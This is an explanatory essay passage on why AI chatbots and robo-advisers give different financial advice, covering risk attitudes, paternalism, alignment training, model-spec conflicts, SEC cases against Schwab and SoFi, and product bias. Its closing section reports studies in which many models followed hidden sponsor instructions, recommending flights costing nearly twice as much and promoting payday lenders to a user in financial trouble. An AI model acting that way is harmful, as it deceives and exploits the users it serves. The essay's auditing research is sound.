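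Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, cautions that the models may be recalling a stored description of themselves without observing how they decide. An accurate description might still be enough for an auditor, but later training could change how a model decides without changing the description. It is therefore safer to treat a stated assumption as a prediction to test. If a model's stated reason for recommending few shares is low expected returns, the auditor can supply a higher forecast and see whether the model recommends more.

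### Value questions in ordinary advice

Suppose that these tests have ruled out errors, forecasts and constraints. The remaining disagreement may then concern one of several value questions, and the most basic is how to weigh growth against shortfall. Assume that a safe investment earns 2 percent a year, that shares earn 5 points more with a volatility of 18 percent, and that returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If Nora invests her $100,000 for 20 years and adds nothing, the two recommendations give her:

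| | 80% in shares | 40% in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome | $270,000 | $211,000 |
| One chance in ten of less than | $118,000 | $140,000 |
| One chance in twenty of less than | $94,000 | $124,000 |

Two advisers can agree on every number here and still disagree about whether a middle outcome $59,000 higher is worth a bad outcome $22,000 lower. It would help to know whether the bad outcome would mean, for example, that Nora takes fewer holidays or that she has to sell her house. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models often gave unstable answers when a bad result was just a lower number, and much steadier ones when the scenario described a serious consequence, such as regulators seizing a bank.

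Advisers also have to weigh present against future spending. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, losing a job cut people's income by about half, and following the language model's advice cut their spending by about as much, even though they had sizable savings. Under the economists' model of rational planning, they would have drawn on those savings and barely cut spending. The language model's advice might reflect a high value placed on the future, an assumption that unemployment will last, or a rule of thumb that ties spending to income.

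When willingness and capacity conflict, better measurement can show how large the conflict is but not which should prevail. Nora gives up some growth if the adviser respects her wish to avoid a risk she can afford, but her family may share the loss if it lets her take a risk she can't.

### Respecting a wish or protecting the client from it

Overriding someone's choice for their own good is paternalism, and the case against it rests on autonomy, a person's right to run their own life. Financial advice raises this issue easily. Some models raised the stock allocation of clients who gave the most cautious answers from 4 to 22 percent after being warned that such answers are unreliable. Nandi and colleagues write that this change corrects a client who answered by mistake but overrides one who meant it, and that a single answer isn't enough to tell which client is which.

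The argument for protecting clients, which also underlies Wealthfront's cautious scoring, is that people overstate their tolerance for risk and may sell when the market falls. A client may even want an adviser who restrains her. But the adviser usually knows much less about her life than she does. Refusing to take any risk can look irrational on a questionnaire and still make sense to someone who lost a house in the last crisis. A client can also be wrong about what will happen without being wrong about what matters to her. If Nora thinks that shares never fall by half, the adviser can correct her without overriding her preferences. If she knows that they sometimes do and still wants them, only a judgment about her good can justify a safer portfolio.

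An adviser can avoid many of these conflicts by asking the client what she meant, which shows whether her answer was a mistake or a settled wish. This worked well in the scripted test by Nandi and colleagues. It does not resolve the conflict when she understands the risk and confirms her answer, but the adviser still thinks she is harming herself.

Paternalism can also be hard to see. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that language models may recommend high savings rates because people tend to save less than they are told to. Suppose an adviser thinks clients should save 10 percent of their income but expects them to manage only two thirds of what it recommends. It might then recommend 15 percent. The average client would save the intended 10 percent, but one who follows the advice exactly would give up another 5 percent of her income every year that the adviser never thought she needed to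 save. She can't object to this reasoning because she doesn't know about it.

### Which personal traits may count

Advice may also depend on traits the client did not choose. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article by Vereckey from MIT's business school, Choukhmane explains that women who followed the models' advice would have about $50,000 less at age 60 than men, mostly because the models recommended fewer shares to them. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in how women and men wrote their questions. The remaining third, roughly $17,000, appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label on the same question from man to woman.

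The label might have activated a stereotype, or the model might have made a reasonable inference. Women live longer on average, for example, and face different risks to their income, and Choukhmane thinks good advice should take such things into account. But there is no accepted standard for how much advice should vary with gender. Better statistics on life expectancy would not provide one, because they describe women as a group, and two advisers with the same statistics could still disagree about whether it is fair to apply them to Nora.

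### Do factual assumptions contain values?

So far we have treated expected returns as facts and risk aversion as a value, but an argument from the philosophy of science blurs this distinction. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

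A provider's values can affect its forecasts. Suppose that shares have beaten safe investments by an average of 5 percentage points a year for a century, with a volatility of 18 percent. If the years are independent, the margin of error on that average is about 3.5 points either way (roughly twice 18 divided by the square root of 100). The true figure could easily be 3.3 or 6.7, the two forecasts that explained the whole gap between Nora's advisers. One provider may choose the low figure because it thinks it is worse for a pensioner to run short of money than to miss out on having more. The two providers would then appear to disagree about the market, but their forecasts would differ because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

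Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to those who have to act. A vaccine may be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so a vet and a pediatrician can't both rely on a single verdict about whether it is safe. They can use the same probability and each apply their own standard.

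This argument works well against the cautious forecast. A provider that uses a forecast of 3.3 percent for everyone, to protect people close to retirement, may also leave 25-year-olds with too few shares. It would do better to use its best estimate for every client, state the uncertainty, and build the caution into the level of risk aversion it sets for each client. Clients could then see the caution and dispute it.

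Rudner had anticipated the proposal and objected that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which itself requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answers that a scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, but he lists the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view. His view also needs a satisfactory theory of what such probabilities are. However this dispute is resolved, somebody has to enter a number before a robo-adviser can produce a portfolio.

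Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the argument to choices researchers make before they reach a final probability. They choose methods, decide which data to trust and interpret the results, and a mistake at any of these steps can affect other people. In studies of whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, a stricter statistical test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. The public never sees most of these choices, so it cannot correct for them. Douglas adds that mistaken statements by scientists can do damage because people treat them as authoritative, and that scientists have a moral responsibility to consider this.

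An adviser makes a choice of this kind when it decides which outcomes from Nora's table to show her. If it shows her only the one-in-ten case, the bolder portfolio leaves her with $118,000, more than she started with. If it shows her only the one-in-twenty case, she has $94,000 and has lost money over 20 years. Both figures are correct and come from the same forecast, but the second will probably frighten her more. An adviser can therefore follow Jeffrey's advice exactly, report only probabilities, and still influence her decision.

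Jeffrey's proposal is easier to apply to advice than to science in general. A physicist can't know every use others will make of a law, whereas an adviser knows who will use the forecast and for what. But many clients ask for a recommendation because they don't want to work through probabilities, and a firm that makes a recommendation must also judge whether it is suitable. The adviser can leave the choice between growth and safety largely to Nora, but not all the choices about data, forecasts and presentation, because she would need to be an expert to make them.

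### Can a model have values at all?

Someone could object that language models have no values to put into their advice and just produce likely text. When Fish and colleagues asked about taking a skydiving class, GPT 5.6 Terra wrote that it had no personal preferences before rating the idea as somewhat unlikely. The large effects of wording also fit the objection, since someone with firm values would not reverse a choice because "saved" was changed to "lost".

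The objection may well be right about what goes on inside a model, but advice can contain a value judgment even if the adviser has no inner life. A robo-adviser's formula for combining Nora's scores of 8 and 4 determines how much weight her wishes get. If one model consistently recommends more shares than another to the same clients, with the same stated returns, the clients bear different risks whether or not either model cares about them.

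Even pure arithmetic involves a value judgment. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models choose more consistently between gambles because they more often calculate the average payout and pick the higher one. Applied to Nora's savings, that rule amounts to a risk aversion of zero. It would put all her money in shares whenever they had the higher expected return, and it would treat the dollar that pays her heating bill as worth no more than the dollar that pays for a second car.

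The objection does limit what an auditor can conclude. A rule that changes with the wording, or that treats gambles and portfolios differently, has no single risk aversion, and assigning it one would overstate its consistency. This may become less of a problem, since Fish and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent attitudes to risk on nearly all of their tests. For now, an auditor can more safely describe how a model trades growth against safety for particular clients, under stated assumptions, than what the model values in general.

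## Where do different attitudes to risk come from?

Human advisers tend to recommend what they would choose for themselves, which researchers call projection. This would explain why Foerster and colleagues could predict a Canadian client's portfolio from the adviser's own, even after accounting for the client's circumstances. But an adviser might also buy an expensive fund for himself just to convince clients that it is worth the price.

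Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, checked this by looking at advisers who had left the industry. With no clients left to convince, these advisers still chased recent winners and bought expensive funds whose managers pick the investments. The researchers conclude that many advisers give costly advice because they sincerely believe in it. In a 2018 draft covering 3,276 advisers and almost 500,000 clients, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that advisers and clients both earned about 3 percentage points a year less than their benchmarks. The correlation between advisers' trading habits and those of their clients was between 0.14 and 0.29, depending on the habit, so advisers do project their own habits onto clients, but only to a limited extent.

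What looks like an attitude to risk may partly be a factual belief. An adviser that believes skilled managers beat the market will recommend their funds to both cautious and risk-tolerant clients.

For *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked 424 professional advisers and 450 lay people in Germany in 2015 what share of their money five invented clients should put into risky investments. The clients were assigned at random, so they could not have chosen like-minded advisers, and nobody earned more by recommending one answer over another. Participants who took more risk in their own portfolios recommended more risk for the clients, as did those who expected higher returns over the next ten years. Training did not remove the influence of personal risk tolerance, which affected the professionals' advice more than the lay people's.

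### Professionals and models with the same clients

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared how people and language models chose portfolios for the same ten invented clients, most of them wealthy. The people were 190 professional advisers in Western Europe and 114 students, who answered between 2019 and early 2020. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. There were seven portfolios to choose from, numbered from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest).

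The researchers gave the models two versions of the prompt. One contained only the client's case. In the other, they first told the model it was one of the human advisers from the survey, gave it that person's age, career and personal investments, and then told it to disregard any bias from this background.

| Who recommended | Average portfolio |
|---|---|
| Professional advisers | 3.68 |
| Students | 3.42 |
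| GPT-4o, client's case only | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o, with an adviser's background | 2.81 |
| Gemini, client's case only | 2.53 |
| Gemini, with an adviser's background | 3.02 |

When the prompt contained only the client's case, GPT-4o recommended a portfolio almost a full step riskier than Gemini did. On the researchers' return assumptions, 100,000 invested for 20 years would grow to about 223,000 with GPT-4o's average advice and 182,000 with Gemini's. When the prompt also included the adviser's background, Gemini's advice became the riskier of the two, although the added text contained nothing about the client. An auditor who used only one of these prompts would have been wrong about which model gave riskier advice under the other.

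Among the professionals, projection showed up only at the risky end of the scale. If an adviser's own portfolio was one standard deviation riskier than average, the odds of recommending portfolio 6 or 7 were 31 percent higher. The choice between the safer portfolios hardly depended on advisers' own holdings.

Gemini also projected when it was given an adviser's background, even though it was told to disregard it. The same increase in the adviser's personal risk roughly doubled the odds that Gemini would recommend portfolio 6 or 7. GPT-4o became more cautious whether the adviser it was impersonating invested boldly or timidly. A company that tells its chatbot to act as a seasoned investor could therefore unintentionally change the advice, and the direction of the change would depend on the model.

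When given only the client's case, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the clients' willingness to take risk almost the same, at 2.59 and 2.62 out of 5 on average. Those ratings therefore probably don't explain the gap in their recommendations. The gap may come from their ratings of how well the clients understood investing, which were 6.1 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 5.0 for Gemini, or from how they turn a client profile into a portfolio.

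### Do language models have a default?

A language model has no savings, so it has no portfolio of its own to project. It could still have a default, meaning the kind of investor it describes when the prompt specifies almost nothing. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* looked for one by telling three models to suppose that they were individual investors and giving them a questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab. The researchers then repeated the test with different personas, such as a risk-averse person or an investor in their fifties. These are the average risk scores, where a higher score means more willingness to take risk:

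| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |

The models have different default attitudes to risk. By Schwab's categories, GPT-4o scored as a moderately aggressive investor and the other two as moderate investors. But their default scores were only 5 points apart, while changing the persona from risk-averse to risk-seeking moved each model's score by 24 to 30 points.

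A model's default attitude to risk also doesn't persist in every persona. GPT-4o had the highest score with no persona, but Gemini had the highest score as an investor in their fifties, because age lowered Gemini's score by only 3 points and GPT-4o's by 10. The default should therefore matter most to someone who tells the chatbot very little. Once Nora has given her age, income and feelings about risk, the model's response to those facts probably affects her advice more than its default does.

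It remains unproven that a provider can predict a model's portfolio advice from its answers to a questionnaire. Fish and colleagues found such a link only for personal dilemmas. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, the models answered only as investors and advised nobody. GPT-4o gave the most risk-tolerant answers in that study, and it also gave bolder advice than Gemini under Baeckström and Matkovskyy's client-only prompt. However, their second prompt reversed that order, and the two studies used different versions of Gemini.

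### Training a model to behave well

Providers train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. This alignment training could make a model more cautious with money as a side effect. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) first measured how willing 50 models were to take risks. They asked each model to describe its own attitude, rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, stake part of $10 on a bet, pick one of six gambles, and divide money between a share index fund and government bonds. Each model did each task 100 times.

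The models' average ratings ranged from 0 to 8.1 on the 0-to-10 scale. Models that ranked higher on a public safety leaderboard tended to be more cautious, but in the two tasks with figures in the main text, the safety ranking accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the risk ranking.

A correlation that weak says little about causes, so the researchers ran an experiment. They took five models and trained them further on 178 sample conversations, each with a good reply and a bad one. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good reply declines to help. The effect was largest for Mistral 7B, a small open model that started with few ethical restrictions:

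| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Stake on the bet (out of $10) | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Choice of gamble (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Investment in the index fund (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 3.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues estimate that, across the five models, a 10 percent rise in a model's score on ethical questions lowers its risk-taking by 2 to 8 percent. They compared each model with itself, so they can be fairly sure that the training caused the change.

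The researchers can't be sure which effect of the training was responsible. After the training, Mistral's score on a test of recognizing sentiment fell from 70 to 17 percent. It also stopped responding properly to instructions about risk, giving the index fund 3.9 out of 10 when told to be risk-loving and 3.6 when told to be risk-averse. A model that gives nearly the same answer to opposite instructions may be damaged as well as cautious. The natural control would be to train the same models on 178 conversations unrelated to ethics, but the paper's main text reports no such test.

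The estimate also depends heavily on Mistral. GPT-4o already got more than 90 percent of the ethical questions right, so the extra training barely changed its ethics score, and its risk-taking barely changed either. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the study, trained only Mistral. The 2025 version added the other four models, but all five date from 2024 or earlier. It is unclear whether alignment training makes current models more cautious. It is also unclear whether it affects their advice, since the tasks measured what the models chose for themselves.

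The training may have changed forecasts too. The researchers had Mistral read transcripts of calls in which company managers discuss their results, and predict whether each company would raise or cut its investment. They scored the predictions from −1 to 1. The average fell from 0.124 before training to 0.001 after it, which they interpret as excessive caution. If so, alignment training could lead a model to recommend fewer shares by making its forecasts more pessimistic, without changing its attitude to risk. However, they also scored a response 0 when the model found no relevant information, so the trained model may simply have made fewer predictions.

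### Gaps in the written rules

Many of the principles that providers train into their models come from written documents, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. These principles can conflict. Suppose a provider tells its model both to respect users' choices and to protect them from harm. Nora wants more risk than she can comfortably afford, so respecting her choice would mean recommending more shares, while protecting her would mean recommending fewer. If the document doesn't rank the two principles, two models trained on it could advise her differently.

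*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to search for such gaps. The researchers drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests like this. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer on both values, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support.

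The disagreement on a request is

D = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2),

where SD is the standard deviation across the models. The researchers counted a D of at least 1.5 as high. If six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2, for example, the average is 3.5, every model is 1.5 away from it, and D is at least 1.5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

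To find out whether this pointed to faults in the rules, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the *Model Spec*. Three other language models judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. All five answers broke the rules in 0.7 percent of cases where the models gave similar answers, and in 9.7 percent of cases where they disagreed most. Five very different answers should include at least one that complies, so if none does, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. The researchers describe requests where helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions.

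More often, the rules leave room for several answers. In a sample of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, all five answers passed in 17.9 percent of cases, and in most of the others some passed and some failed. If a document permitted both a 50 percent and a 65 percent equity share, Nora's advice would depend on which model she used, even though neither model had broken a rule.

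The judges also had trouble with the rules, with any two of them agreeing on 68 to 77 percent of the answers. In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan software assesses risk, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answer acceptable, but OpenAI's o3 judged it a violation because the model had not explained that it wasn't a licensed professional or suggested seeing one. The share of highly disputed cases in which all five models fall short therefore depends on how strict the test is, rising from 9.7 to 49.4 percent if an objection from any one judge is enough.

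An auditor of financial advice could use this method, but only for models that share the same rules. When Claude and Gemini disagree about Nora, both may be following their own providers' documents perfectly. It would be better to look for a gap in the rules where GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini disagree. In the test by Chawla and colleagues, these two models gave cautious clients very different risk scores, although their difference in size could also explain this. To prove that a gap causes disagreement, a provider would have to rewrite the rule, retrain the models and see whether they converge.

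Zhang and colleagues also found that each provider's models tend to favor certain values. Claude models consistently put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favored efficiency. Yet in the Bond University test, a later Claude model recommended more risk on average than GPT or Gemini did. The comparison spans different model versions and tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that ethical training by itself makes a model's financial advice more cautious.

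### What the models read

The most popular explanation for differences between models is their training text, but it has the least direct evidence. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that their 50 models differ because of design, training text and alignment training, but their experiment tested only alignment training. The Bond University researchers guess that models learned to be cautious with older clients from financial writing about retirement, but this is also untested.

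Training can instill a way of choosing. The *Self-Interpretability* experiment did this deliberately with GPT-4o, which makes the guess about financial writing more plausible. Testing the guess would require two models that differ only in that one was trained on text without the warnings about retirement. If that model still became cautious with 62-year-olds, the explanation would be wrong. Outsiders can run this test on small models, but for commercial ones they would need the providers' data and a great deal of computing power.

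The difference in how much American and German robo-advisers invest in equities may reflect each country's investing habits or the designers' personal tastes. Comparing the designers' own portfolios with the rules they wrote would be a simple way to find out.

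## Can comparison show that an adviser favours its provider?

A provider's earnings can also shape its advice. A provider has a conflict of interest when it gains from advice that is worse for the client. The clearest known case among robo-advisers is Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which the broker Charles Schwab advertised as having no advisory or hidden fees.

Every Schwab portfolio held some cash, from about 6 percent for the boldest clients to almost 30 percent for the most cautious. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. Suppose Nora had $100,000 in the service, with $10,000 of it in cash. If the bank paid her 0.5 percent and lent the money at 3 percent, it would keep $250 a year, as much as it would earn from an openly stated fee of 0.25 percent on her whole portfolio. (The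 interest rates are only illustrative.)

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. But the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that Schwab's own data showed the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk under most market conditions. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the cash level was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

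Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to the clients harmed, made up of about $52 million in forfeited profit and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested the evidence. The company responded that it had designed the service to give competitive returns in different markets and help clients through volatile periods, in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*.

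### What outsiders could have seen

A cross-provider audit in 2015 would have picked out Schwab quickly. Betterment and Wealthfront, two independent rivals, kept their clients' portfolios almost fully invested.

The auditor could also have compared Schwab's own clients with each other. Schwab's defense of holding cash works well for a cautious client but much less well for one who wants as much growth as possible, and that client also got at least 6 percent in cash. Anyone could then have asked how a service without an advisory fee made money, and found that Schwab owned the bank that held the cash.

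All of this would have justified suspicion, but Schwab could have replied that it expected lower returns from bonds than its rivals did. A provider that expects low enough returns from bonds will put more of its clients' money in cash, even if it earns nothing from that cash.

The internal analyses removed this defense because they showed how Schwab expected the cash to affect its clients' returns. A comparison with Betterment could not have shown that, or how Schwab settled on the amount of cash, which was the main point of Grewal's accusation. The SEC's charge was also about disclosure. An adviser may legally hold cash and earn money from it, but may not mislead clients about either.

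### SoFi changes its funds

In a second case, the robo-adviser SoFi Wealth sold other companies' funds in about 20,000 client accounts on April 12, 2019, and bought two new ETFs sponsored by its own parent company. The sales had tax consequences for many of the clients.

According to the SEC (2021), SoFi Wealth had not told clients that it preferred its parent's ETFs or that this preference created a conflict of interest. It also wanted the clients' money in the new ETFs to market the SoFi brand and to make the funds easier to trade by giving them a large investment on their second day of trading. SoFi Wealth paid a $300,000 penalty, or about $15 per account, again without admitting or denying the findings.

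An auditor who looked only at the percentage of the portfolio in equities could have missed the switch, since replacing one equity fund with another need not change that percentage. Recording the fund names and asking about the same client in both March and May would have revealed it, because the client's answers were the same but the parent company's funds had appeared in the portfolio as soon as they existed.

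Even that would leave an innocent explanation, because the new ETFs might have been the best on the market. JD Supra, a legal commentary site, reports from the SEC's order that SoFi's investment committee did not consider any other outside funds as replacements. This counts against the innocent explanation, but it is also information from inside the company.

### From a lead to evidence

An unusual recommendation is a reason to investigate whether an adviser favours its provider, but it doesn't prove that it does. Among fifty robo-advisers, one has to hold the most cash and another the most gold, and an auditor who checks enough products will find something unusual about every provider. The earlier finding that services offering more share funds recommend more shares is also only a reason to investigate, because nobody knew what the services earned from each fund.

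A difference between advisers is more suggestive of favouritism if the auditor used the provider's sources of revenue to predict it, and wrote the prediction down before looking at the portfolios. A match is then harder to put down to chance. For example, a company that owns a bank gains when clients hold cash, and a company that runs funds gains when its adviser recommends them.

Timing adds more. If the tilt appears when the provider starts earning from the product, and goes away when the earnings stop, most other explanations fail, because a provider's forecasts and values have no reason to change on those dates. The auditor does have to check that the whole market didn't change at the same time. One way is to subtract the change among rivals:

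effect = (provider after − provider before) − (rivals after − rivals before).

Suppose a robo-adviser raises its cash share from 2 to 12 percent after its parent company buys a bank. Over the same months, its rivals go from 2 to 5 percent because interest rates have risen. That leaves 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points to explain, assuming that without the bank, the adviser would have raised its cash share as much as its rivals did.

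Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how such evidence adds up:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the provider favors itself / chance of the evidence if it doesn't).

The figures below are invented. They start from a one in ten chance that a provider favors itself.

| Evidence | Times likelier if the provider favors itself | Resulting chance that it does |
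|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% |
| Advice tilts towards a product that earns the provider money | 4 | 31% |
| The tilt appeared when the revenue began | 10 | 82% |
| The tilt went away when the revenue ended | 5 | 96% |

With the first piece of evidence alone, the provider is still more likely to be innocent than not. An oddity that earns the provider nothing is not evidence of favouritism, because it is about equally likely under both explanations. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the chance of favouritism stays at about 10 percent.

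### The audit of human advisers

Economists applied this reasoning to human advisers before anyone applied it to software. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar had trained auditors visit financial advisers while posing as ordinary clients. The researchers gave the auditors different portfolios, chosen so that good advice would earn the adviser money in some cases but not in others.

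Some clients chased funds that had recently done well, a habit that costs them money but makes it easy to sell them the next fashionable fund. Others already had a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, and the best advice for them was to leave it alone, which earns an adviser very little. The advisers encouraged the clients who chased returns, and urged even those with good index portfolios to buy actively managed funds with higher fees. These mistakes were in the advisers' financial interest, whereas mistakes made from ignorance alone should have had no particular connection with their pay.

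The design only needs a prediction of which mistakes an adviser with something to sell would correct and which it would leave alone, not a correct portfolio for each client. An auditor can use it to test a chatbot or robo-adviser by presenting clients who already own assets. If a bank's assistant warns Nora about holding too much cash at another bank but never about holding too much at its own, the difference is stronger evidence of favouritism than either answer alone. Testing software is also cheaper and more consistent, because a hired actor never plays the same client in exactly the same way twice.

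Advice that earns the provider more money still doesn't prove that anyone meant to exploit clients. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that Canadian advisers bought themselves the same expensive funds they recommended to clients, even after leaving the industry. A firm can profit from bad advice by hiring people who believe in it. Similarly, a provider could keep a rule because it is profitable, even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. The client pays the same either way, so an audit can be useful to her even if it doesn't establish the motive.

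### The favorite products of language models

A language model can also favour particular investment products. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 for this bias. Its 16,200 prompts combined a budget, a time horizon, an attitude to risk, the state of the economy and a category of product, but left out age and occupation. Some prompts asked for stocks, others for mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts or a whole portfolio. Each model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 567,000 queries.

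To measure how concentrated the recommendations were, the researchers used the Gini index, which economists normally use for inequality of income:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ).

Here n is the number of different products a model recommended, and xᵢ is how often it recommended product i, with products ordered from least to most recommended. If a model recommends four products 25 times each, G is 0. If it recommends three of them once each and the fourth 97 times, G is 288 / 400 = 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four products. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of products grows.

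The researchers also calculated the index for the amounts the models recommended investing. For stocks it ranged from 0.91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.98 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the averages for the other types of product were about as high. Such high scores can be misleading because the index ignores products that a model never names. A model that recommended only Apple and Microsoft, in equal amounts, would score 0, while one that recommended the same two stocks and occasionally mentioned a thousand others would score close to 1.

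The amounts are easier to interpret. This table shows the share of all the money for stocks that each model put into the two most common favorites:

| Model | Provider | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 26% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 24% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | 14% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 13% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Not a favorite | 16% |
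| Qwen-Plus | Alibaba | 32% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 19% | 14% |

Apple and Microsoft were two of the largest companies in the world, so any sensible list would include them. But each made up less than a tenth of the US stock market, and most of the models recommended far larger shares than that. All seven models also favored mutual funds from the American company Vanguard, and Gemini 1.5 Flash put 93 percent of its mutual fund money there.

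The models also had different favorites. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second choice was a little-known ticker, BSJF, with 22 percent of the money. Gemini's first choice among stocks was actually a fund that tracks the 500 largest American companies. In whole portfolios, Qwen-Plus put 65 percent into mutual funds, GPT-4o gave the most to savings and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most to stocks. Claude named 2,961 different stocks and Gemini named 278. The overlap between the stocks named by any two models was at most 0.39.

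### A favorite is no proof of payment

In the table, GPT-4o put 27 percent of the money into Microsoft, about twice the 13.6 percent average for the five models from other providers. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, GPT-4o's provider, so the tilt is in the direction that a conflict of interest would produce.

Ownership is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's large allocation to Microsoft, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo also came from OpenAI, after Microsoft had invested in the company, but it put 14 percent into Microsoft, the same share as Google's and DeepSeek's models. Google's Gemini put 5 percent into Google's parent company, less than DeepSeek-V3 or either OpenAI model did. If providers trained their models to promote the companies behind them, they did so very unevenly.

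Zhi and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences come from their training text, in which famous companies appear far more often than obscure ones. They did not test this, but it would explain why models from rival companies share so many favorites. It would also explain why models favor Vanguard. Writers on personal finance have recommended its cheap index funds for decades, so a model could learn to do the same without Vanguard paying for it.

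A model's preference for certain investments can even work against the company that uses it. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), a study of models in investment analysis, describes a firm that wants to invest in energy but whose model has a persistent preference for technology. This preference hinders the firm's plans and earns it nothing.

Changing the prompt also does little to remove a model's favorites. Zhi and colleagues tried four changes, including an instruction to treat every group fairly, and the concentration index fell by only 0.02 on average. A tilt that persists when a client asks for fairness is therefore not a sign of a hidden sponsor. The researchers suggest that providers may one day sell places in the answers, as search engines do in their results. An audit that started after that would have trouble telling the paid favorites from the old ones, so it is worth recording what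 models recommend now, while nobody is paying.

### Telling a model to favor a sponsor

Researchers can separate favoritism toward a sponsor from an existing brand preference by assigning the sponsor at random. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, did this with 23 models acting as assistants on a travel site. Hidden instructions encouraged the model to prioritize flights from a few sponsoring airlines but did not require it. When a customer asked for a flight, the model received two options, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The sponsoring airlines changed from trial to trial, so a model's preference for a particular brand would cancel out.

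Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a separate test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Payday lenders make short-term loans at very high cost.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them with openly available weights. The first five rows of this table come from the original study and the rest from the repetition:

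| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 100% |
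| Phi-4 mini | 17% | 79% |

The same instruction therefore has very different effects depending on the model that receives it. A bank that builds its savings assistant on one model may get an assistant that promotes products eagerly, while a bank that gives identical instructions to another model may get one that often fails to follow them. All of these models are at least a generation old. Flights are also simpler than portfolios, because a traveler who takes the more expensive of two similar flights loses money, whereas two funds nearly always differ in some way that could justify the price.

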